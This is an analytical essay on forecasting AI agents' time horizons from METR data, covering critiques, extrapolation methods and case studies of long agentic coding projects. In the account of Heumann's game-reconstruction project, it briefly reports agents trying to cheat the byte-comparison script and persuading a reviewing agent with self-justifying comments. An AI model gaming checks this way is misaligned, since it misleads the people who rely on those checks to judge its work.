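Other forecasters have estimated the horizons of recent models indirectly. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This method avoids the ceiling of METR's test, but it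 assumes that the relationship between index and horizon holds beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

### Whether human time is a good measure of difficulty

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin accuses METR of relying on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR replies that the people it timed are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This shows that they were competent, but also that they were not typical programmers.

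The direction of the bias is less clear than the criticism suggests. If METR's testers are faster than most engineers, the recorded times are too short and the horizons too low. But the testers were new to each task, and METR says its times are probably longer than an expert would need for familiar work. Naam cites a gap of up to ten times between a generally skilled programmer and a specialist in the field. A tenfold gap equals 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. So if an agent matches METR's testers on eight-hour tasks, a company's own specialist might do the same work in less than an hour.

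An error that changes the length of every task by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If every task takes a typical engineer twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles, but the ratio between one model's horizon and the next stays the same.

ErnestScribbler tested this by recalculating the results under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Accounting for these people raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

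The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check. The recorded times would then be too short for the hard tasks in particular, and true progress would be faster than the plot shows. For example, if each recorded doubling in task length represents 1.1 doublings for a typical engineer, a doubling time of 131 days becomes 119.

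Nguyen and Fithian raise a more basic question: whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI at all. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they fitted a more flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, which they assumed was the same for all the models. When they repeatedly fitted the curve to four fifths of the data and predicted the rest, it predicted success better than a version of METR's method.

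Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty turned out to rise very little with task length. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is on average hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes 3, so a small improvement in a model can move its horizon from 4 minutes to 15. Outside this range, the usual assumption works fairly well, so going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much bigger achievement than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

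This weakens comparisons between older models more than between recent ones. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the flat range in March 2023, and the best models had left that range by December 2024, when o1 appeared with a horizon of 40 minutes. On METR's figures, that roughly tenfold rise took 21 months, while the next eighteenfold rise, to Opus 4.6, took only 14. If much of the earlier rise was easy, ability may have accelerated more than METR's plot suggests.

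Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Neither their calculation nor METR's uses release dates, so neither method forces the points onto a rising line. But their result suggests that horizons could mislead on longer tasks. If there is another flat range among tasks that take several days, a modest improvement could make the next models appear to leap ahead, whereas if difficulty rises unusually fast there, real progress could look like a standstill. They recommend publishing plots of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, so that readers can see which kind of range a model has reached.

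### Realistic tasks and the 50% bar

Witkin also objects that the tasks are contrived. METR itself had already listed many of the ways they differ from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended problems. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks limit its resources or penalize mistakes, and it can often start again after an error that a programmer at work couldn't undo, such as deleting a customer's data.

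Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace a large share of office workers. METR largely agrees that its results don't settle that question. In its first paper, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, so the trend may carry over to other kinds of work even if the number of hours doesn't.

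His criticism applies less to the narrower question of whether agents will be able to complete a self-contained programming task with clear instructions and a reliable test, because METR's tasks are close to the right sample for that. They are a poor sample of vaguer work, such as maintaining an old system.

The choice of tasks also gives companies a way to raise their scores. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's earlier set had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests, even if the model got no better at ordinary programming. The choice of tasks can also lower a score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Anthropic's caution about dangerous security skills may have been part of the reason. METR has since added many tasks and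 keeps some of them private, so companies can't train directly on all of them, but they can still train on similar ones.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus accepts METR's figures for the sake of argument but criticizes the standard of success. He calls a 50% success rate a low and arbitrary bar, since the main weakness of these systems has been unreliability. He adds that Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks only at that level, and that there was plenty of room left on the same tasks at 80% or 95%.

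METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Mistakes in the test would also matter more, since even a perfect agent would fall short of 99% if 2% of the tasks were scored wrongly. METR still expects reliability to follow the same trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

If β stays the same, the formula implies this, with the horizons for stricter standards lagging behind. For the imaginary agent with a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings behind the 50% horizon. At 131 days per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about ten months, and the 99% horizon would reach it in about two years and nine months.

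But β sometimes changes. When Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Mythos Preview later reached about four hours at 80%, according to the version of METR's chart that Naam reproduces. METR had revised its tasks in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a nearly ninefold increase is too large to dismiss easily. Reliability improved, though not steadily from model to model.

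Marcus's remark about the remaining room also helps forecasters. The 80% horizon, at four hours, is well below METR's 16-hour ceiling, and agents still fail often enough at tasks of that length for the test to measure their ability. The 80% horizon can therefore track progress for some time after the 50% horizon has become too long to measure. It is also closer to what someone needs to know before giving an agent a job. No comparable measurements exist for 99%, so the 3.6 minutes in the example above comes only from extending the curve into a range where METR has too few suitable tasks to test it.

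## Extending the trend six to twelve months

The simplest way to turn a measured horizon into a forecast is to assume that it will keep doubling at a steady rate. If the best agent's horizon today is h₀ and the doubling time is d, the best horizon after a time T will be

h(T) = h₀ × 2^(T/d)

where T/d is the number of doublings. With a horizon of five hours and a doubling time of six months, a year brings two doublings and a horizon of 20 hours.

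In January 2026 Cotra forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. On Planned Obsolescence she later worked out what different stretches of METR's data would have implied:

| Stretch of data | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 1.7 | 16 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | 118 days | 3.1 | 43 hours |
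| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 3.4 | 54 hours |

Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She had not done these sums at the time, and instead used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours. She then added a little in case the recent, faster trend was real. The horizon would have to double every 122 days to grow from five hours to 40 in a year, which is about as fast as it grew over the previous two years. Her forecast therefore implied only about a 20% chance that it would grow that fast in 2026.

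The forecast looked too low within weeks. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, which it soon corrected to 12. Even the fastest trend in the table would have reached only about eight hours by then. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by then. The formula gives much the same answer with a starting point of 12 hours in early February and the 2025 doubling time.

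Nobody can score the January forecast exactly, because METR's original tasks can't measure horizons that long. The strongest model on that scale dates from April, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will start to write software they now buy, gives its horizon as 17.4 hours. If that figure is roughly right, even the old pace of one doubling every seven months would have brought the record to about 38 hours by December.

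Cotra found two mistakes in her method. She had counted from the start of January, although the five-hour model dated from 24 November. Starting from the right date raises the three results in the table to about 19, 53 and 68 hours. Her larger mistake was relying on a seven-year average when progress had sped up. She thought she would probably have done better to extend only the previous year's trend.

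### How much of the past to use

Malo and colleagues tested how well an early part of the trend would have predicted later models. They fitted a line to the leading models released before February 2025, when the first coding agents of the current kind appeared, and compared it with the eight leading models that METR measured afterwards. All eight had longer 50% horizons than the line predicted. The median model's horizon was 3.6 times the prediction, a gap equal to about eight months of progress at the later pace.

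The older trend's eight misses out of eight are weaker evidence against it than eight independent misses would be, because if a line rises too slowly, every later model will lie above it. The test shows that the pace changed once, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering, but it can't show whether the pace will change again.

A trend fitted to a shorter stretch of data adapts faster to such a change, but it includes fewer models, so each one has more influence. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an essay on METR's January figures, notes that METR's first hint of a faster trend was based on only six models. The essay also estimates a doubling time of three months from the 2025 data, while Cotra's estimate is 3.5 months. That difference raises a year's growth from about 11 times to 16.

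Other forecasters' estimates fall between the long-run pace and the fastest one. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, which raised their expected growth over a year from 4.5 times to between 6 and 8 times. Malo and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days, based on all the leading models since 2023.

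A second set of tasks supports a figure in this range. WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and its creator asked language models to estimate how long each problem would take a typical AI researcher. *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, but gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, three times METR's figure. When the creator corrected the models' estimates using his own for three of the problems, the horizons fell to between a third and an eighth of their former length, while the doubling time rose only to 5.7 months. The two benchmarks therefore show fairly similar rates of progress, but their estimates of the level agents have reached differ widely.

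### The starting point matters more than the pace

For a forecast of a year or less, uncertainty about the current time horizon matters more than uncertainty about its growth rate. Over 12 months, the horizon grows 10.8-fold if it doubles every 3.5 months and 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven, so the faster forecast is 3.3 times the slower. Over six months, the factors are 3.3 and 1.8, and the faster forecast is only 1.8 times the slower. But the upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than 12 times the lower end, 5.3 hours. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, wrote of these results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

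The table combines both kinds of uncertainty. The middle column of results covers two cases, because six months at the fast pace and twelve months at the slow pace produce the same number of doublings.

| True horizon of Opus 4.6 | After 6 months, slow pace | After 6 months, fast pace, or 12 months, slow pace | After 12 months, fast pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 10 hours | 17 hours | 57 hours |
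| 12 hours | 22 hours | 39 hours | 129 hours |
| 66 hours | 120 hours | 217 hours | 711 hours |

With these numbers, forecasts based on the two doubling times would take more than two years to differ by as much as the uncertainty about where agents stood in February. That uncertainty was smaller a year earlier, in February 2025, when the upper end of METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 3.3 times the lower end. Forecasts based on the two doubling times differ by the same factor after one year.

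The two errors are connected. If the true horizon for Opus 4.6 were higher, the recent pace would be faster too, so a forecaster who started too low would probably also assume growth that was too slow.

Fitting a line to many models makes a forecast less dependent on the newest one. Malo and colleagues extend their line and expect the 50% horizon to reach a 40-hour working week around December 2026 and a 167-hour working month around September 2027 (range April 2027 to February 2028). The slower trend since 2019 gives dates of November 2027 and November 2028. At 80% success, the horizon is forecast to reach a working month between September 2028 and August 2030.

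The ten-month range for the working month is too narrow. Malo and colleagues obtained it by repeatedly fitting the line to random selections of the models, which accounts for differences between models but not for METR's choice of tasks or its estimates of how long the tasks take people. Their data also end with models from April 2026.

A forecaster also has to say which tasks the horizon refers to. In the spring, Greenblatt estimated on the Redwood Research blog that horizons were about 20 times as long on tasks that are easy to check as on METR's tasks. At 131 days per doubling, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

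### Whether the curve will bend

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant. There are serious arguments that it will shrink, which would make growth faster than exponential, and serious arguments that it will lengthen.

One argument for faster growth is that steady gains in agents' ability to repair their mistakes would lengthen the horizon faster and faster. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of the hours of human work that a task contains, and any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs 70% of its mistakes, 3% of the hours contain one that ruins the task, and its 50% horizon is about 23 hours. Repairing 80% would raise the horizon to 34 hours, repairing 90% would raise it to 69, and repairing all of them would remove the limit.

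Agents also fail at some quite short tasks for reasons other than random mistakes, such as lacking a skill, and better recovery would not help with those failures. If random mistakes were the only cause of failure, an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth.

Another argument, which Cotra makes on Planned Obsolescence, is that people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several programmers, but they nearly always divide a year-long project into smaller pieces. Few tasks take a year in the way that finding a bug takes an hour. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others doing the pieces. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the time a large team would need. Once tasks passed about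 the length that agents reached in 2026, the time one person would need would grow much faster than the difficulty measured this way.

Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a project benefit from knowing the wider purpose of their work, even when every goal is written down. She suggests that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this knowledge might itself be a two-month task. However, agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more plans and notes than a human team would.

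*METR Time Horizons* argues that progress will slow. It attributes the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of the computing power used for training, so companies could expand it very quickly. If its share rises from 1% to 10% in a year when the total grows 3.5 times, the computing power for reinforcement learning grows 35 times. Once its share reaches half, it can at most double, and after that reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. The essay therefore forecast that the doubling time would return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. If that happened halfway through a year that began at the 3.5-month pace, the horizon would grow about sixfold over the year instead of elevenfold.

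A commenter on the essay points out that growth in the 80% horizon already seemed to have slowed. The horizon rose quickly up to o3 in April 2025, but Opus 4.6 lies on a fairly straight line with o3 and GPT-5.2. This suggests that part of the jump in Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was noise.

So far the slowdown has not appeared at Anthropic, where METR found progress in October 2026 to be about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR was confident this acceleration did not come from faster growth in the company's training compute. METR also saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the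 investigation.

Whether the trend speeds up, holds steady or slows down makes little difference to a short forecast, unless the change is abrupt. The next table shows what happens if the doubling time starts at 4.3 months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
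| 10% less time | 2.7 times | 8.6 times | about 150,000 times |
| The same time | 2.6 times | 6.9 times | 330 times |
| 10% more time | 2.6 times | 6.0 times | 83 times |

In the top row, the horizon becomes infinite after 43 months. Zvi warns that small changes in acceleration can make dramatic differences to a forecast. This is true over three years, but over six months they make almost no difference, so a forecaster's time is better spent finding out what current agents can do.

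### Whether "exponential" means anything

Gregory Lewis thinks the argument about the curve's shape is partly misconceived. To say that ability is growing exponentially, one needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in ability. Temperature has such a scale, since the step from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as from 20°C to 30°C. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale. A higher score usually means a better model, but the size of the difference depends on the test.

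Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't necessarily double its ability, even though twice as many hours of human work is a definite amount. If ability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes, would be more than twice as able as Opus 4.5, at 293. The two and a half months between them would then have brought a larger advance than all previous progress in AI, which Lewis thinks almost nobody believes.

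He also shows that METR's exponential curve reflects a simpler trend in the percentage of its tasks that the best models solve. That percentage has risen roughly in a straight line, with a steeper slope since 2024, and each gain of about six percentage points corresponds to one doubling of the horizon. He argues that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady progress to harder tasks would look like exponential growth when measured in hours.

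Lewis suspects that the acceleration of 2024 may be partly an artefact too. METR's test combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, scores would start to rise faster when models reached them, even if progress were steady. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in Epoch's capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizon by 40% that October. Lewis replies that many new reasoning benchmarks appeared around the same time as models trained to reason, so both measures may be distorted in the same way. He calls his evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML shows no such acceleration, as he would expect from a single benchmark, but it includes very few models from before 2024.

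This objection doesn't apply to much of short-range forecasting. A prediction that agents will pass half of METR's 40-hour tasks by next June doesn't depend on any scale of ability, since METR could give agents the tasks and count how many they pass. Even if the test itself caused the 2024 bend in the trend, a forecaster can extend the later trend to predict results on the same test. Lewis accepts that measures can rank models, and he recommends arguing about concrete outcomes such as security incidents, spending and employment.

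The objection is more damaging to the idea that a trend will continue because it is exponential. The same results form a straight line when measured as the percentage of tasks solved and an exponential when measured in hours, and the straight line has to stop at 100%. At six percentage points per doubling and 131 days per doubling, scores would rise from 80% to 100% in about 14 months. The data so far don't show what would happen on harder tasks.

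### Extending other measures

Since METR's original scale ran out, forecasters have turned to quantities that they can still measure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no fixed ceiling as long as someone keeps adding harder benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. At five points per doubling of METR's 80% horizon, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, which multiplies it by about seven. Malo and colleagues give an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the strongest model of April 2026, so at this rate the horizon would reach about 22 hours in April 2027.

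The conversion is the weak part because nobody has checked it for the newest models. Epoch AI also warns that the index's zero point and units are arbitrary, and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

A single strong model can mislead here as well. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best models had been gaining 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only one point above the trend, according to an Anthropic statement that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. That analysis had already said that Mythos Preview's lead might not last, because the model was probably unusually large, and that Anthropic might train more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones.

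The AI Futures Project prefers to extend coding uplift, which is how many times as productive software engineers are with AI as without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the benefit is the uplift minus one, and the group assumes that this benefit doubles at a steady rate:

u(T) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(T/d)

In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the doubling time at five months. The formula then gives an uplift of 3.3 after six months and 6.3 after a year. He thought an uplift of about 20 would correspond to an Automated Coder. To reach that, the benefit would have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, until May 2028.

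Uplift is closer than a benchmark to what companies want to know, but it is very hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's doubling time, a starting uplift of 1.2 delays the Automated Coder by about a year, to 33 months away, while a starting uplift of 4 brings it forward to 13 months away.

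Surveys are also a poor guide to the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff reported a productivity uplift of 1.25 times, then 4 times seven months later, so the gain over working without AI had apparently grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. By October, those who used the strongest internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had answered informal polls with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

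Revenue is much easier to measure. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds that the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how many chips a company uses to serve customers instead of training models. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters assumed that it was currently growing only five to seven times a year, because they expected growth to slow. It is also unclear how much revenue a company would have when it reached an Automated Coder. The group's earlier *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that revenue trends change all the time.

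*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) gives an example of how badly extrapolating from a short stretch of revenue can mislead. Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would multiply it by 81 and take it to about $800 billion a year, roughly the revenue of the world's highest-earning company. Cotra's lesson about preferring recent data therefore doesn't extend to a single quarter, which is too short.

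In August the AI Futures Project found that extending the trends in horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence. But the same three forecasters chose the inputs for all three estimates, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards the answers they already believed, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had made each estimate. In November, Lifland and colleagues extended several measures again, to the Superhuman AI Researcher, and the resulting dates were further apart. Self-reported uplift gave a date in mid-2028, while the models' research taste gave 2027.

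### What insiders can already see

All these methods start from the best model the forecaster knows about, and people inside AI companies know about newer ones. When METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, it saw results from three unreleased models. Anthropic finished training one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

These models changed the estimate of the trend. Infobae reports that the system card Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times. With the newer models included, METR arrived at 1.9. The internal results also ruled out the view that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Someone who looked only at public models could still have argued this, Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

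Suppose a company releases its models three months after it finishes training them, and an employee and an outsider both forecast the best public model six months from now. The employee knows what the company will release in three months, and only has to extend the trend over the other three. For the employee, the gap between forecasts using the fast and slow doubling times shrinks from a factor of 1.8 to about 1.35. This advantage is smaller if the company delays a release or holds a model back, or if its own tests are too easy to show how good the new model is.

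## Very large tasks that are cheap to check

On one kind of software, agents in early 2026 were far ahead of any trend forecasters could draw through METR's tasks. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but agents using that model were producing programs that would take a person months. Ryan Greenblatt had not expected this. He thought the agents could easily check their own work on all of these programs.

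Greenblatt calls such tasks "easy-and-cheap-to-verify". Good enough tests aren't hard to write and are inexpensive to run, and a failure shows the agent what to fix. His boldest forecasts are for tasks of this kind that also need few new ideas, meaning ideas that aren't already on the internet. Writing a faster copy of an existing file converter meets both conditions. Inventing a file format that takes up a tenth less space is just as cheap to check, because a program can measure the files, but it requires a new idea.

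### The test-and-repair loop

Suppose an agent has to copy that file converter. It runs the old converter on a thousand varied files and stores the results as tests. Its first version passes 300 of them. The agent picks a failure, sees that dates before 1900 come out wrong, changes the code and runs all the tests again. This time 312 pass, so it keeps the change. If a change breaks something else, the agent finds out within a minute and tries another, and it can keep working this way for days.

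The agent never has to plan the whole project in advance. Each round needs only a fair chance of an improvement and a reliable way to recognise one, so a bad decision wastes time but seldom ruins the project. The tests may be wrong or incomplete, so on the Redwood Research blog, Greenblatt suggests having several agents write separate sets of tests, or having an agent improve the tests during the work.

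Easy checking also helps during training. Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can mark the model's attempts, and METR (2026) notes that any task a program can mark can become training material. Greenblatt wrote that he had not properly accounted for how easy checking helps both in training and at work.

Some tasks can be checked during training but not during the work itself. A company can train a model to predict the results of past experiments because it already has those results, but an agent predicting a new experiment can't look up the answer. Greenblatt thinks agents do much worse on tasks like this than on tasks they can check themselves, and that the further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check is much smaller. If he is right, most of the advantage of checkable tasks comes from agents checking their work as they go.

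A hobby project from the autumn of 2026 shows how much agents' success can depend on how their work is checked. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how the developer Maurice Heumann had agents reconstruct the source code of a 2009 shooting game from the finished program. For the first month, they wrote very readable code that behaved wrongly, with some of the game's logic missing and some invented. Heumann had one agent review the others' work, but it had no objective standard to apply, and the others' comments justifying their changes tended to persuade it.

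Heumann then took the compiler the game's makers had used and wrote a script that compares each rebuilt function with the original, byte by byte. At first the agents tried to cheat the script. After three months in all, they had rebuilt 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original. Trying to rescue the first month's code took longer than starting again would have. Heumann also made other changes, such as removing all the comments, so the script may not be the only reason for the improvement.

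### Greenblatt's estimates and trials

Greenblatt estimated that on 1 March 2026 the 50% horizon of public models was somewhere between a month and several years on tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas. The estimate assumed a good scaffold and a human-sized budget. He had previously expected the gap between these tasks and METR's to be about 4x rather than 20x, and he now thought a gap of well over 100x was plausible.

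Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is 240 hours, or six working weeks, which is near the bottom of his range. A gap of 100 times gives about seven months, and a three-year horizon would require a gap of about 500 times.

He thought the 90% horizon was much lower. He explains that a 50% horizon mostly reflects differences between tasks, since an agent tends to succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others. An agent may therefore finish a project that would take a person a year and still fail at one of the same general kind that would take two days.

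Greenblatt's own trials don't show agents completing anything that long. They did three to 12 months of useful work on his two large software projects, which was at most a third of either job and possibly less than a hundredth. They often chose poor priorities and tended to treat the work as finished before trying any difficult improvement. Greenblatt thought that even someone who knew little about the project could have spotted many of the mistakes. He also thought that 15 minutes of human advice a day would have helped a lot, although the agents weren't very good at using advice. He has since found methods that he thinks would have made most of the low-quality code acceptable.

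Another trial may explain why he limits his forecasts to tasks that need few new ideas. He asked agents to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well, and where results were easy to check. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. They could test their work as in the software projects, but testing helped them much less.

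Greenblatt judged these results himself and has not said what the tasks were, so other people can't repeat the trials. The public demonstrations are therefore better evidence, though most come from companies that sell the models.

### Whether a large project is many small ones

Greenblatt explains why agents can work for a long time on one task. Ajeya Cotra's argument on Planned Obsolescence, that agents able to do two weeks of work might manage projects of any size, has three premises:

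- Long projects divide into shorter tasks.
- Agents can do the shorter tasks reliably.
- Agents can also do the dividing, and keep records good enough that no single agent has to understand the whole project.

Cotra supports the claim that projects can be split into parts by giving examples of increasingly long projects. A browser game that takes eight hours to build has parts, but whoever writes the rules keeps having to change the graphics. In a month-long project such as an online shop, two programmers can agree on a design, and then one can build the checkout while the other builds the stock list. She allows for exceptions, such as a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year.

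Steve Newman, the founder of Scalyr, disagrees. In his Second Thoughts essay, he points out that an engineer who finishes one part of a system also learns about the rest, such as a quirk in the data or a useful way to test similar code. Twenty such small lessons may eventually lead the engineer to rethink the whole design. If a fresh agent does each part and then loses its memory, nobody puts the lessons together.

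Newman had seen projects of both sizes. In 2005 he and two friends built the first version of what became Google Docs in four months, and they could keep the whole system in their heads. In Scalyr's much larger system, a seemingly minor code change could slow down work across thousands of servers. Halfway through the project, the company lost its largest customer. After months of discussion, the team decided to rebuild its plans around speed and low cost, a decision that didn't belong to any of the parts into which they had divided the work.

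Agents have to do the short tasks almost perfectly, because small errors build up. Suppose an agent gets each piece of a project right 95% of the time. It checks each piece and redoes it until the check passes. The check never rejects good work but misses some bad work.

| Share of bad pieces that the check catches | Chance that all of 50 pieces are right | Chance that all of 500 pieces are right |
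|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 77% | 7% |
| 99% | 97% | 77% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |

A project ten times as large needs a check that lets through a tenth as many errors. Cotra's conclusion is therefore most convincing for work that is easy to check, where agents can get close to the bottom row. The calculation also doesn't account for pieces that are correct on their own but don't fit together.

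Cotra herself doubts that agents can do all the work of dividing up a large project. She suspects that splitting up a six-month project might take two months, in which case agents would need a two-month horizon instead of a six-month one. At METR's pace of one doubling every 131 days, they would get there about seven months sooner, but a project's size would still matter.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether a task's size will keep limiting agents. Newman assumed it would. Starting from a two-hour horizon, he calculated that agents would reach 100-person-year projects around 2035 if the horizon doubled every seven months, or in the early 2030s if it doubled every four. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, with a doubling time of 131 days, gives early 2031. If Cotra's argument were fully correct, agents could reach such projects soon after they mastered two-week tasks.

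### How long a large task really is

Tom Cunningham's proposal to measure tasks by a large team's calendar time would change the scale itself. A bug that takes one person 20 hours to find would take a team about as long, since extra people hardly help. But suppose a team of 20 can finish a 2,000-hour project in three weeks, or 120 working hours. The project is 100 times as long as the bug for one person but only six times as long for the team. At 131 days per doubling, agents would need 2.4 years to get from the bug to the project on the first measure and 11 months on the second.

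Cotra says the two measures have given very similar results on METR's tasks, which go up to about 20 hours. Past results therefore can't show which measure better predicts what agents find difficult. A team's time would also be harder to measure, because it depends on how large and well organised the team is, and METR already struggles to pay individuals to attempt the longest tasks.

A reader who replied to Greenblatt proposed measuring a task's length instead by how long each person would have to stay on it if any number of people could take turns. A huge team could rebuild an existing program this way, with each person staying a few days to pick a failing test, run the original to see what should happen, and fix the code. The reader expected such a team to make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and to leave code that was hard to maintain, which is roughly what agents do.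 On this measure, Greenblatt's tasks of months or years may be only a few days or a week long.

Greenblatt thought this was reasonably likely. He added that a week on the new scale would mean much more than a week on the old one, since agents that reached it could carry out large projects by working in relays. But if the reply is right, a forecaster can't infer from agents' success at a year-long rebuilding job that they will manage a one-month problem that nobody can divide.

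### Rebuilding programs that already exist

The C compiler that helped change Greenblatt's mind is a good test of these arguments, because its maker described the human help and the defects in detail. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions for a chip. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini set 16 agents, all using Claude Opus 4.6, to write one from scratch without internet access. Each agent claimed a job by writing a small file that named it, did the work, merged it with the others' work and took another job. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three families of chips and passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard test suites.

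Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and tools around the agents and wrote none of the compiler's code himself. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks. His most important help came when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. With hundreds of separate tests, each agent had been able to work on a different failure. The kernel was a single job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini found a way to divide the job. He had GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the kernel's files and left a random selection to the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had handled, so each agent could look for a different bug.

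The result could not replace a real compiler. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the agents couldn't make their own version of the code small enough. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix such limits, but their fixes frequently broke something else. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, passes on a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler Clang. Lattner was generally impressed and thought rewriting and translating existing software was becoming work for AI, which made good design more important. Progress had also been quick. Opus 4.5, less than three months older, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

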